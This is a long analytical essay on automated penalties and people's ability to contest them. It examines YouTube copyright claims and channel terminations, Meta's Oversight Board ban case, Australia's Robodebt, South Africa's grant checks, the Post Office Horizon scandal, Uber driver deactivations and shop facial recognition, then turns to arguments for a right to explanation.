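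YouTube publishes figures for each stage. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* gives the latest totals from the company's transparency report.

| Content ID in 2025 | Number or share |
|---|---|
| Claims | 2,502,941,368 |
| Claims that uploaders disputed | 12,840,608 (0.51%) |
| Disputes resolved for the uploader | 67.42%, or about 8.7 million |
| Appeals that uploaders won | 75% |
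| Claims that reached the last stage | 10,698 |
| Last-stage claims that led to a lawsuit | Fewer than 1%, so at most 106 |

The 67% of disputes resolved for the uploader may include disputes over valid claims, so it is not necessarily an error rate. In an earlier edition of the report, YouTube explained that these disputes ended either because the claimant released the claim or because it did not respond in time. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* confirms that an unanswered claim expires after 30 days. A label might ignore a dispute over a valid claim because the video earns almost nothing. YouTube gives one figure for both outcomes, so outsiders cannot tell how many claimants reviewed the dispute and conceded.

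In *7 Takeaways from YouTube’s Copyright Transparency Report*, which covers the 2021 figures, Plagiarism Today doubts that a 30-day wait counts as a result in the uploader's favour. If a video about that week's news is blocked for a month, it may miss most of its potential audience. The article also makes the fair point that the figures contradict the common belief that claimants automatically reject every dispute.

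The 0.51% is also a poor measure of error. Many uploaders may accept a mistaken claim because the video earns little, because they do not know the law, or because they fear a strike. If, hypothetically, 2% of the undisputed claims were wrong, about 50 million claims would be mistaken, nearly six times the number of disputes that ended in the uploader's favour. EFF, an American digital-rights group, objected to YouTube's favourable reading of its own 2021 figures. It argued that creators lack the time and money to lobby for improvements and cannot leave in protest because they have no comparable platform to move to.

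Dispute rates vary widely with the circumstances of a claim. In 2025, uploaders contested 9.9% of the removals that rightsholders requested through YouTube's public webform, about twenty times the rate for Content ID. YouTube judged more than 6% of webform requests to be likely false claims of ownership, which is one reason it restricts Content ID to a few thousand approved rightsholders. Uploaders also have more reason to contest a webform request because it takes the video down. Within Content ID, uploaders disputed 1.13% of manual claims and 0.54% of automated ones, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. People may make more mistakes than the software, or they may handle the harder cases that it misses.

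Hardly any of these disputes reach a court. Even at the last stage, almost all of the 10,698 uploaders' cases ended because the claimant did not sue, so YouTube's figures mainly show which side gave up.

### Strikes and terminations

YouTube's Community Guidelines system uses classifiers to estimate whether a video or comment breaks a rule, starting when a user tries to publish it. YouTube says its systems may make a decision without human review when they have "a high degree of confidence", but that in most cases they send the item to a trained reviewer. An automatic penalty therefore requires more confidence than a flag, but the company's explanation gives no figure for either threshold. In its FAQ, YouTube says it automatically removes spam and copies of videos that reviewers have already rejected.

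YouTube normally issues a warning for a first violation and a strike for the next. A creator cannot post for one week after a first strike, or for two weeks after a second. Each strike lasts 90 days, and YouTube terminates a channel that receives three within that time. Creators can appeal a strike or a termination. Copyright strikes are separate and can also end a channel.

YouTube can terminate a channel without first issuing strikes for a single case of severe abuse, or if it judges that the whole channel exists to break a rule. The second ground matters most for spam. A reviewer can point to the moment in a video that contains a threat, but a finding of spam often concerns a pattern across hundreds of uploads, each of which may look harmless.

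The owner of a terminated channel loses every video on it. YouTube's *Channel or account terminations* adds that the company may withhold unpaid earnings and refund advertisers, and that the owner may not use or create any other channel. The owner has a year to appeal but can no longer download the videos from YouTube, so an owner who kept no copies has lost the best evidence of what was published.

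From April to June 2026, YouTube removed 11.15 million videos for breaking its rules, according to Business Standard's *India leads the world in YouTube video takedowns, ahead of the US*. Software first detected about 11 million of them. Reviewers may have checked some of these before YouTube removed them, so the figure doesn't show how many removals software decided on its own.

In the same quarter the company terminated 2.73 million channels, 84.5% of them for spam, deceptive practices and scams. Those terminations removed another 86.68 million videos. So YouTube removed nearly nine in ten videos because of a decision about the channel, without necessarily finding a violation in the video itself. YouTube says it removes spam automatically, so people may have reviewed only a minority of these terminations in advance, but the published totals do not include that share.

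The number of channel terminations varies widely. Clownfish TV, a commentary channel critical of YouTube, gives the company's total for July to September 2025 as 7,456,811, which YouTube attributed mainly to financial scams run from Southeast Asia. Comparisons with earlier years need care because YouTube's list of reporting changes says that since April 2025 it has counted each terminated channel only once per period and has moved some deceptive practices into the spam category.

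### Channels that YouTube judges to be related

The ban on other channels covers those the owner already has, those she acquires later, and any in which she appears repeatedly or prominently. Without this rule a scammer could move to a new channel within minutes. PPC Land, a news site on online marketing, reports that YouTube uses both automation and people to find related channels and terminate them. SlashGear's *A Popular Tech YouTuber Was Banned* points out that it is not clear how YouTube decides that channels are related.

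Enderman, who makes videos about Windows and had more than 350,000 subscribers, lost his channels in November 2025. According to the email about his second channel, it was linked to a Japanese channel that YouTube had terminated over copyright strikes (PiunikaWeb, 2025). Enderman said he had nothing to do with the Japanese channel. He later got his channel back, and a couple of other users with the same complaint thanked YouTube for restoring theirs.

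The email gave Enderman a reason, but he could hardly answer it. A creator can contest a strike by pointing to the video, but to contest a link to another account, he has to show that he does not know or control a stranger's account without being told what the two have in common. A shared address, device or payment detail might have an innocent explanation, but he can offer one only if he knows which detail was shared. YouTube has a reason to keep its signals secret, because scammers who knew them would avoid them. It could still tell an established creator what kind of connection it found, or show the details to a reviewer outside the team that made the decision.

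Even a low error rate may also produce many false links, just as comparing every pair of exam candidates produces chance matches. Suppose that software compared each of the 2.73 million channels terminated in one quarter with each of the roughly 3 million channels that earn money on YouTube, which is about 8.2 trillion pairs. If it wrongly linked one pair in 10 billion, about 820 earning channels would be at risk. YouTube may well compare far fewer pairs and require several signals, so this is not an estimate of its actual errors.

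### The dispute of November 2025

Enderman's case was one of many that creators publicised that month. Several said that YouTube had rejected their appeals within minutes. On 8 November YouTube's support account, TeamYouTube, told a creator who had been waiting since 1 October that "appeals are manually reviewed". Five days later, according to PPC Land, YouTube terminated the channel of Nani Josh, an animator with 650,000 subscribers, for spam and scams. Josh said that every video was original and that YouTube had rejected the appeal in five minutes.

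YouTube answered the complaints on 13 November. Its staff had spent a week reviewing hundreds of social media posts and the channels they were about, outside the usual appeals process. They upheld the vast majority of the terminations, reversed a handful and found no bugs. Some of the channels that stayed terminated had mass-uploaded low-value or automatically generated videos, copied other creators' work with few changes, or added shocking violence to the end of animated videos.

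Creators and YouTube could both be telling the truth. The people who complained in public were not a random sample, and some were presumably spammers hoping to get a channel back. The company's review covered much the same group, and its staff applied standards that outsiders could not check. Neither the complaints nor the review can establish the error rate among millions of terminations. If only one termination in a thousand was wrong, YouTube would have removed about 7,500 legitimate channels in the third quarter of 2025. Finding no bugs does not rule this out, because a system can produce false positives without a bug.

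The quick rejections suggest but don't prove that no person reviewed the appeals. YouTube accepts only one appeal per termination and answers later ones automatically, which could explain some of the quick rejections. A reviewer might also need only a few minutes to recognise an obvious network of scam channels. If Josh's account is accurate, it is much harder to believe that anyone could assess the work of an animator with 650,000 subscribers and write a considered reply in five minutes. Only YouTube has the records that would settle the question, showing who opened the appeal, for how long and with what material.

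The reversals are better evidence because YouTube itself overturned its decisions. In December it terminated SplashPlate, a Pokémon channel, for evading an earlier ban. Another channel had copied one of SplashPlate's videos, watermark included, and YouTube's systems apparently misidentified SplashPlate as the copier. TeamYouTube told the creator more than once that the decision was final. A day later, after the case had attracted wide attention, the company restored the channel and acknowledged that he had not broken its terms. A reviewer who compared the two videos would probably have noticed the watermark, so the initial refusals suggest that nobody compared them.

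Search Engine Journal's *YouTube AI Enforcement Questioned As Channels Get Restored* describes other creators who recovered their channels after their posts drew attention on X. They said that YouTube did not tell them what had triggered the ban or how to avoid another. Publicity had become a second way to appeal, which favours people who already have an audience. Under EU law, creators can also take their case to a certified dispute body. The creator of Chase Car, a channel about electric vehicles, said that one of these bodies had found his termination wrongful but that YouTube had not acted on the ruling as of his last update.

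Creators had asked for more specific notices, and YouTube said in November that it was working on fuller descriptions of the policy at issue, with timestamps. On its help page about terminations, YouTube still promises an email with the reason but does not say how detailed that reason will be. A creator whose notice cites "spam, deceptive practices and scams" may not know whether the problem is copying, a misleading link or the number of uploads, and each would need a different defence. EU law requires platforms to give users a statement of reasons.

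Rijo (2026), in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*, reports that in August 2026 the Copyright menu in YouTube Studio, the creators' control panel, became a Claims menu that shows copyright matches and privacy notices together. The new menu offers four grounds for disputing a claim that a video uses an AI likeness of someone. These grounds help a creator choose an argument, but they concern single videos, which YouTube blocks without a strike, and would not have told Enderman how his channel was connected to the Japanese one.

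### The Oversight Board and a disabled Instagram account

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sends some disputed decisions to the Oversight Board, an independent review body. The Board dealt with individual posts until Meta asked it to examine a permanent account ban. It upheld the ban on 4 June 2026 in its *Multiple Case Decision* (2026).

The Oversight Board's full decision, *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*, describes an account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of its posts showed a bullseye over the face of a female journalist, and a third made sexual accusations against her. Meta reviewed these posts together only after she complained to employees she knew. After the employees' first referral, Meta removed the sexual accusation and gave the account a strike. After their second, it found the threats and disabled the account.

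Meta normally uses strikes, as YouTube does, but Meta's expire after a year. It had restricted this account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but the restrictions only stopped the owner from broadcasting live. The account was close to the number of strikes at which Meta disables accounts but had not reached it, so Meta relied on a separate rule that allows a ban for a single violation if it is serious enough.

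The Board agreed that the threats justified a permanent ban, but it criticised Meta's delay in acting, which had left the journalist exposed to clear threats for too long and denied the account holder opportunities to correct his behaviour. Meta did not publish the restrictions it imposes on Instagram accounts before disabling them, and its reviewers had no detailed framework for deciding when a single violation is serious enough to disable an account. They also had no intermediate penalty for such violations. Facebook suspends accounts for increasing periods, but Instagram does not, and the Board thought a long suspension might sometimes be fairer than a permanent ban.

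The Board set out principles for Meta and other platforms. Users should be able to find clear rules on permanent bans and should receive detailed reasons, including whether automation or a government request played a part. They should be able to explain in writing why they are appealing, and platforms should prioritize human review in borderline cases. The Board also wants platforms to publish meaningful figures on disabled accounts and to share information about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence. This last proposal could protect people like the journalist, who said the man had harassed her through several accounts. It could also lead other companies to penalize a user because of one company's mistake, unless each company checked the evidence for itself.

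More than 750 people sent the Oversight Board comments that met its terms. Many wrote that Meta had never explained why it disabled their accounts, or that they could not appeal. Others said that Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. A commentary, the Oversight Board's *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision*, describes "a constant drumbeat" of complaints from users who can see no reason for their bans. The Board did not investigate these accounts individually, so the comments show what users experience but not how often Meta is wrong.

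Meta defended its approach to the Board, saying that strikes and warnings are meant to educate users and that judging severe cases one by one allows it to "remain flexible and respond swiftly to high-risk accounts". The case was favourable to Meta because the company chose to refer it, its own experts had reviewed the account before the ban, and the threats were obvious. The Board has not yet decided the harder kind of case, in which software disables an account and the owner denies wrongdoing.

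### The case for automation

Platforms could not check everything by hand. YouTube held 29 billion videos in December 2025, according to Omdia research reported in Advanced Television's *Research* (2026), and users add hundreds of hours of video every minute. At 300 hours a minute, about 54,000 people would have to watch for eight hours every day to see each new upload once. Content ID produces nearly 7 million claims a day, and no rightsholder could search for that many copies without software.

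Speed is just as important, because a video does most of its harm while people can watch it. In an older edition of its enforcement report, YouTube stated that 55% of the videos it removed had no views and another 25% had ten or fewer. Many removals protect people who cannot easily protect themselves. Child safety accounted for 68.2% of the videos that YouTube removed for rule violations between April and June 2026. Instagram missed the threats against the journalist, and better automatic detection might have found them before she had to ask for help.

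YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, told Time magazine in December 2025 that AI moderation was improving "literally every week" and had become more precise. MoistCr1TiKaL, a prominent YouTuber, replied that software should only flag channels and that a person should decide every termination, the heaviest penalty.

High volume is a weaker reason to automate terminations than to automate detection. The 2.73 million terminations in one quarter come to about 30,000 a day. If each took ten minutes to review, about 625 people working eight hours a day could check them all. Difficult cases would take longer, and hurried reviewers might simply approve the software's recommendations. But a company with $10.3 billion in advertising revenue in a single quarter could probably afford many more reviewers.

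The delay caused by human review would be a bigger problem than the cost. Scammers open channels in bulk, and a fake investment scheme may take people's money while its channel waits for review. That justifies acting at once against a channel that is a few hours old and has no audience, but it doesn't justify terminating an animator with 650,000 subscribers without a proper check. For established channels, YouTube could hide the suspect videos immediately and leave the permanent decision to someone who has seen the evidence and read the creator's reply.

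## Automated penalties in welfare, work and shops

Benefit agencies and employers also act on automated flags, often against people who cannot go long without the money. In the five cases below, different obstacles kept people from questioning wrong results. Most of the failures did not involve machine learning.

| Case | What failed | What kept people from questioning the result |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | An official rule that invented income | Recipients had to disprove the debt |
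| Social Relief of Distress grant, South Africa | A crude rule about bank deposits, and outdated databases | Regulations often treated the automated check as final |
| Horizon, Britain's Post Office | Accounting software with bugs | Prosecutors did not have to prove that the software worked |
| Uber drivers, Europe | A policy of letting software suspend people | Drivers learned too little about the reasons |
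| Facial recognition, British shops | Mistaken matches and mistakes by staff | Shop and supplier each answered for only part of the process |

Of these systems, only facial recognition certainly depends on a learned model. Robodebt used arithmetic, the South African grant used bank and database checks, and Horizon was ordinary accounting software. Uber's fraud checks may have used a learned model, but the Dutch regulator objected because nobody looked at the result before a driver lost work, and that objection would apply equally to a simple formula.

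### Robodebt's averaging rule

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's federal government ran from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid benefits, some dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. Beach (2026) describes the method in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the judgment that approved the latest compensation. The Department of Human Services took a person's income from tax records and spread it evenly over the fortnights of the period under review. It then compared this assumed income with what the person had reported while on benefits. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the person had to explain the difference or the department recorded a debt.

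Spreading income evenly works only for people with steady earnings. Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of the year, then loses her job and draws a benefit for the other 13. She correctly reports that she earned nothing while on the benefit.

| | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | None | Full benefit |
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
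| Earnings the rule assumed | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Apparent undeclared earnings while on benefit | – | A$1,000 |

Over 13 fortnights she seems to have hidden A$13,000. The resulting debt depends on how fast the benefit falls as earnings rise. Under an invented rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight, she appears to owe 13 × 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = A$5,200. A woman who worked all year for A$1,000 a fortnight and hid it while drawing the same benefit would owe that amount. Both women have the same annual income in the tax records, so nobody can tell from that total which of them broke the rules.

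The error also tends to disadvantage the recipient. If she earned Y over the year and actually averaged a per fortnight during n fortnights on benefits, the rule overstates her income for those fortnights by n(Y/26 − a). This is positive whenever her average earnings were lower on benefits than over the whole year, and people often claim benefits because they have lost earnings. Peter Whiteford, who examined averaging for the public inquiry into Robodebt, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially likely to have uneven earnings because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

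### Having to disprove a debt

The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by cutting their later benefits, seizing tax refunds and taking money from bank accounts. Justice Murphy, who approved the first settlement, wrote in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) that many recipients were vulnerable and "ill-equipped to properly understand or to challenge" the debts. People who objected to that settlement described financial hardship and thoughts of suicide. One mother told the court that her son had killed himself after the government demanded money she says he did not owe.

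A fuller explanation would have helped recipients only partly. It could have shown a recipient that the department had averaged her income, and so where the mistake was. But to correct the figure, she still needed payslips or bank statements showing when she had earned the money. For an old debt, that could mean tracing records of a casual job from five years earlier. The government had far more staff, money and information for working out when she had earned it.

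An income mismatch can still be a good reason to ask questions. The first class action covered about 648,000 people, and for about 202,000 of them officials had worked out the debt from payslips, bank statements and other information the recipients supplied. Murphy thought most of them would probably lose at trial, because their debts rested on accurate information. Robodebt's central mistake was to reverse the burden of proof by treating every unexplained mismatch as a debt.

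Some recipients challenged their debts successfully. Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt, but the government kept using it on other people. The government also had legal advice that debts based on averaging were unlawful. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview on the website of Australia's financial regulator, notes that the scheme was already under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Beach thought it was certainly clear by 2017 that the scheme was unlawful, more than two years before it ended. An appeal that corrects one debt does little for everyone else if the agency can keep using the same rule.

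The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by Catherine Holmes, was the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia. In July 2023 it reported that averaging, as the department used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. In the preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, Holmes calls averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable". She writes that officials rushed the scheme into operation with remarkably little interest in whether it was legal or how it would affect recipients. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* quotes the report's finding that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal". The Commission put most of the blame on people who designed and defended the scheme, and a more accurate computer would still have applied their rule.

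### What the government paid

The first settlement mainly compensated people for the time they had been without their money. The government had already promised to cancel the A$1.763 billion in debts and refund the A$751 million. In June 2021 the court approved a further A$112 million, including legal costs, for about 394,000 people. An independent referee assessed A$8.4 million as reasonable legal costs, which left roughly A$260 each. Murphy saw little evidence at that stage that ministers or officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and he remarked that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation.

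The Royal Commission then obtained evidence that the recipients' lawyers had lacked. Two recipients, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, applied in 2024 for permission to appeal against the first settlement because of this evidence, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). In 2025 the government agreed to a new settlement of up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million was compensation and the rest was for legal and administrative costs. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Rowland called the scheme "illegal and immoral" and blamed the previous government, which her party had opposed. But the settlement contains no admission of liability.

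Beach approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. He wrote that the scheme's authors and promoters had acted in "contumelious disregard of individual rights", a much harsher view than Murphy had taken five years earlier. He also allowed the recipients to add a claim for misfeasance in public office, which is the knowing or reckless misuse of official powers. Because the parties settled, that claim never went to trial.

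The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share the compensation. Payments would average about A$3,500 if all of them qualify, after deductions for the lawsuit's funder, the lead claimants and the lawyers the court heard as independent critics of the deal, but individual amounts will vary widely. Under the proposed terms, most people from whom the government had recovered debts calculated by averaging income could choose a fixed payment of A$750 to A$1,750. Anyone who wanted more had to prove their losses, with medical evidence for an illness. The settlement also covers people with a psychiatric illness caused partly by the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to that death.

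Those 125,000 claimants are at most 29% of the 433,000 people from whom the government unlawfully claimed debts. The others may have suffered less harm or decided that the refund was enough, but some may have missed the notice. The government knew who they were because it had sent them the debts, yet the new scheme pays only those who applied. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives October 2026 to March 2027 as the expected period for fixed payments. People who asked for an individual assessment may have to wait until at least mid-2028, thirteen years after robodebt began.

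### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for people with no income and no other grant. It pays R370 (about US$23) a month, a little over half of the food poverty line, the official estimate of what a person needs for enough food. Although a refusal is not formally a penalty for wrongdoing, it works much like one for the applicant, because an automated check has contradicted her statement that she has no income and she loses the money.

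The legal scholar Gaffley describes how the checks worked after new regulations took effect in April 2022. People could apply only online. Software looked for income in applicants' bank accounts and searched government databases, and in many cases the regulations treated the result as definitive. One test was whether the applicant had received any bank deposit. If a woman's brother lent her R500 for medicine, or her neighbour used her account to receive money, the check could count that as income. The databases were also out of date and full of errors, so they probably listed some unemployed people as employed.

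These mistakes are easy to understand and would often be easy to correct. The applicant could show a message from her brother about the loan, or a letter from an employer confirming that she had left. In Australia, a recipient who found her old payslips could have her debt recalculated. A South African applicant might have equally good evidence but nowhere useful to send it, because the regulations gave the automated check so much weight and she could appeal only online. Appealing online would have been especially hard for anyone without a phone or a reliable connection.

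The number of people receiving the grant fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million by 2022, which Gaffley attributes to the updated application process. Some people may have found work and others may never have qualified, so the fall doesn't show how many were wrongly refused. But the government estimated its target group at about 18.3 million, so either the estimate was far too high or the process excluded millions of people who needed the money. A check that wrongly refused 1% of that group would exclude about 183,000 people.

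The Institute for Economic Justice, a South African think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the regulations in court. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of them unconstitutional and invalid, including those authorising the automated bank and database checks. It found that the online-only process affected the rights to equality and social security. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal had not yet heard the case when Gaffley wrote.

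The claimants challenged the regulations themselves, so a final victory could help everyone those rules exclude, which the tribunal cases in Australia could not do. The government has a practical argument, since officials could hardly interview 18 million people about their bank statements every month. Gaffley accepts that automated decisions are not inherently unlawful. The state could keep automated checks for most applications and let staff consider evidence from applicants who say a deposit was not income.

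### Horizon and the Post Office

Britain's Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. Bugs in the software made it look as if money was missing, and the Post Office held the people running the branches responsible. Computer Weekly's *Accountability in algorithmic injustice* reports that more than 700 staff were wrongly victimised and prosecuted.

One of them, Chris Trousdale, left university at 19 to take over his family's village post office. Less than two years later, head office told him £8,000 was missing. He was interrogated and his home was searched. He says he pleaded guilty to false accounting, which he had not committed, because he was told he would otherwise face seven years in prison.

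In principle, an expert with the transaction records and Horizon's code could have retraced how a balance came about. Trousdale could not, and a British legal rule meant that prosecutors did not have to prove that a computer system was reliable. A branch manager who knew he had taken nothing still had to find a fault in his accuser's software. Robodebt recipients at least had a chance of finding their own payslips, but the evidence that could clear Trousdale was in the Post Office's system.

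### Uber's automated deactivations

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), announced a fine of €824.99 million against Uber for letting software deactivate drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. The AP handled the case because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands. It found that Uber had broken the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which generally forbids leaving decisions that seriously affect a person to software alone.

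Uber's software monitored how people drove and what passengers thought of them. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* gives two examples of suspected fraud: taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare, and accepting trips without intending to complete them. CNIL, the French data protection regulator, cooperated on the case. Its statement *Automated decisions* (2026) separates the Dutch regulator's findings by the reason for the deactivation.

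| Reason | Temporary deactivation | Permanent deactivation |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected fraud | AP: fully automated. Uber: usually brief | Not among the AP's findings. Uber: always reviewed by a person |
| Low customer ratings | AP: fully automated | AP: fully automated when ratings stayed low. Uber: never automated |

The AP and Uber therefore disagree most sharply about drivers who permanently lost their accounts because of low ratings. Sterling reports that Uber denied ever automating permanent deactivations. DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026) reports only that Uber "no longer" does so, so it may once have done so. DutchNews quotes Uber's statement to Reuters, the agency Sterling writes for, and the difference may only be a loose paraphrase.

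Temporary suspensions can also do serious harm, because a driver earns nothing through Uber until the account reopens. A detour flag is often easy to answer if the driver knows which trip caused it. He might have avoided a closed road, or the passenger might have asked to stop on the way. A person who looked at the trip before suspending him could have asked him about it. *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) quotes a statement by the AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, that a human being should have looked at these decisions first.

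The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions. AP spokesman Mark Schenkel said drivers were told too little about why they were deactivated to understand the decision properly or challenge it (Newman, 2026, *Uber fined €825m by Dutch privacy watchdog over driver-account deactivations*). Uber says its policies include human review and a way to dispute suspensions. The AP accepts that the violations have stopped.

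Computer Weekly reported the account of a British Uber driver it calls Ernest, whose case was not part of the Dutch decision. He had completed about 2,500 trips over two years and had just bought a Mercedes on finance to qualify for better-paid work when the app told him, without giving a reason, that he had been dismissed. Uber first accused him of fraud and later said that he had rejected too many jobs. He would need records of the suspect trips to answer the first accusation, but to answer the second he would need to know how many jobs he had rejected and whether any rule forbade it. Three years later he was still contesting the dismissal and did not know which accusation he had to answer. Uber did not respond to Computer Weekly's questions, so this is only his side.

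Uber calls the fine disproportionate and points out that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers a single year and leaves out everyone suspended on suspicion of fraud. The AP has not published a total, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, so outsiders cannot judge how many drivers lost work or how many of the flags were wrong. The AP's finding does not depend on the flags being wrong, because the law forbids fully automated decisions even when they are correct.

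The size of the fine reflects Uber's turnover more than the number of drivers. It is about 1.85% of the company's worldwide turnover in 2025, and the legal maximum is 4%. Uber has appealed and there is no final court decision yet, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Courts have reduced or overturned other large privacy fines, so the amount may change.

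The case began when representatives of 171 French drivers took the drivers' complaints to the French regulator in 2020. Six years later, the drivers have a regulator's finding in their favour, but the fine does not compensate them. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group that helped the drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

### Facial recognition in British shops

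Facial recognition in shops, like Workday's hiring software, divides responsibility between its supplier and the business using it. Computer Weekly calls this "the problem of many hands" and gives the example of Uber Eats couriers who lost work after failing identity checks that used Microsoft's facial recognition. Shoppers in Britain have had the same problem after alerts from Facewatch, which supplies facial recognition to thousands of shops.

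Facial recognition systems in shops compare the faces of people entering with a watchlist of suspected offenders and alert staff when a face seems similar enough to one on the list. TechRadar's *‘Shaking from head to toe’* reports that staff at Home Bargains, a discount chain, wrongly accused a man of shoplifting when he and his wife had come in for vitamins. At Budgens, a supermarket, staff told a woman to leave because she had supposedly stolen "loads of meat" the week before, but she and her husband had not been to that shop for months.

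Several mistakes could lead to such an accusation. The software may confuse two people who look alike, which is a failure of the learned model. Staff may have put an innocent person on the watchlist. Or the software may be right but staff may stop the wrong person, as happened to one woman when the system had identified the people walking in behind her. A shopper would need the watchlist image, the record of the alleged theft and an account of what staff did after the alert to find out which mistake occurred. The shop and the supplier may each hold only some of this information.

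Facewatch told TechRadar that it "takes responsibility for its technology and processes", that retailers are responsible for how their staff deal with customers, and that legal liability depends on the facts of each case. This division is reasonable, and Facewatch says it works with the retailer after a false alert to establish what happened. But a shopper who doesn't know whether the software or the staff made the mistake cannot tell which company to complain to. The shops did not help her work this out. Home Bargains did not answer TechRadar's questions, and the owner of the Budgens brand refused to comment on the record.

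The civil liberties group Big Brother Watch invited Facewatch and Sainsbury's, a supermarket chain that is introducing facial recognition in 200 stores, to meet wrongly accused shoppers at the House of Commons. Neither company sent anyone. Facewatch said that it doubted the event would be balanced and that it had offered to answer questions afterwards. It also objected that campaigners present exceptional incidents as typical. False alerts may well be rare per visit but still affect many people. If 3,000 shops each scanned 1,000 people a day, an error rate of one in a million would produce more than 1,000 false alerts a year.

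A shopper can make a subject access request, which under British data protection law obliges a company to disclose the personal data it holds about her. Big Brother Watch helps people do this, but the process is slow and requires them to hand over more personal information. Even then, the company may not remove her face from the watchlist, and she may be accused of the same thing on her next visit.

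## Why a penalised person may be owed reasons

Many of the people described so far lost a grade, a channel or an income without learning why. The systems that penalised them also made mistakes, so it is hard to tell how much of the wrong lay in the mistakes and how much in the missing reasons. To separate the two, suppose that a university fails every student its AI detector flags. The detector cannot give reasons for its flags, but of every 1,000 students it flags, 999 cheated and one did not. Anna is one of the 999, and Beth is the student who wrote her own essay. The university knows that there is probably someone like Beth, but it cannot tell her from Anna.

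Philosophers and lawyers have offered four main arguments that the university owes these students reasons. They support giving different kinds of reasons, and some lend little support to Anna's claim.

### Correcting mistakes

A person can rebut a charge only if she knows what it is. An institution that hears no rebuttal will leave some mistakes uncorrected, and a mistaken penalty can do serious harm. Anyone who imposes a penalty should therefore give the grounds early enough for the person to respond. Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, applies this argument to American government agencies, which must give notice and a hearing when they take away someone's liberty or property. Adequate notice covers the issues, the evidence and how the agency decides.

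One of her examples is a food-stamp recipient in Colorado whose claim failed in the state's benefits software. A caseworker may have entered a wrong fact about how the recipient got her money, or the programmers may have contradicted official policy by writing a rule that people staying temporarily with relatives were not homeless. The recipient would need evidence about her own life to correct the fact, but a legal argument to challenge the rule. She could not know which to prepare without knowing how the software reached its result.

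Beth needs a reason even more because her detector is so accurate. Suppose she produces a version history that 80% of honest students and 20% of cheats could produce, as in the earlier example. After the flag, the odds of guilt are 999 to 1, and the version history reduces them only to about 250 to 1, so a panel that trusts the arithmetic will still put the probability of her guilt at 99.6%. To reach even odds, she would need evidence 999 times more likely to come from an honest student than from a cheat. A reason would let her challenge the flag itself. If she learned that her essay had matched a chatbot's answer, she might show that both had copied a passage from the assignment sheet. The flag would then lose most of its weight as evidence, however good the detector's record.

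This argument does not apply to Anna, because there is no mistake in her case to correct. But the university cannot tell the two students apart until it has heard them both, so in practice it has to offer Anna whatever it owes Beth.

The obvious objection is cost. Under a test from the US Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, courts weigh the person's interest and the probable benefit of an extra safeguard against the government's interests, including the expense. Citron expects that courts applying this test would refuse to pay an expert to analyse a benefits program for one claimant. She replies that the agency pays the expert once, while every later claimant benefits from the corrected program. Suppose, with invented figures, that the expert costs $50,000, a wrong decision costs a claimant $2,000, and the correction lowers the error rate by one percentage point. A court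 that considers one case at a time would weigh the $50,000 against an expected benefit of $20, although the expected benefit over 10,000 cases is $200,000.

This works well for the programs Citron was writing about, where a programmer can find a faulty rule and rewrite it. But Beth's detector may contain no faulty rule, so an expert who discovered why it flagged her might save her grade without lowering its error rate. The cost objection is therefore stronger against explaining a learned model than against explaining a benefits program, though a university could still afford to hear Beth's side.

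### Being able to speak for oneself

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, starts from a broader interest, which she calls informed self-advocacy. It consists of being able to influence the rules, to plan one's life around them, and to hold decision-makers to account when they apply the rules wrongly or unfairly. Josef K., the protagonist of Kafka's *The Trial*, can do none of this, because the authorities arrest and execute him without ever telling him the charge. Her argument has four premises:

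1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy when an institution has authority over them and they cannot reasonably avoid it.
2. Opaque rules and software threaten that interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information do.
4. Institutions can provide these explanations at a cost that nobody could reasonably reject.

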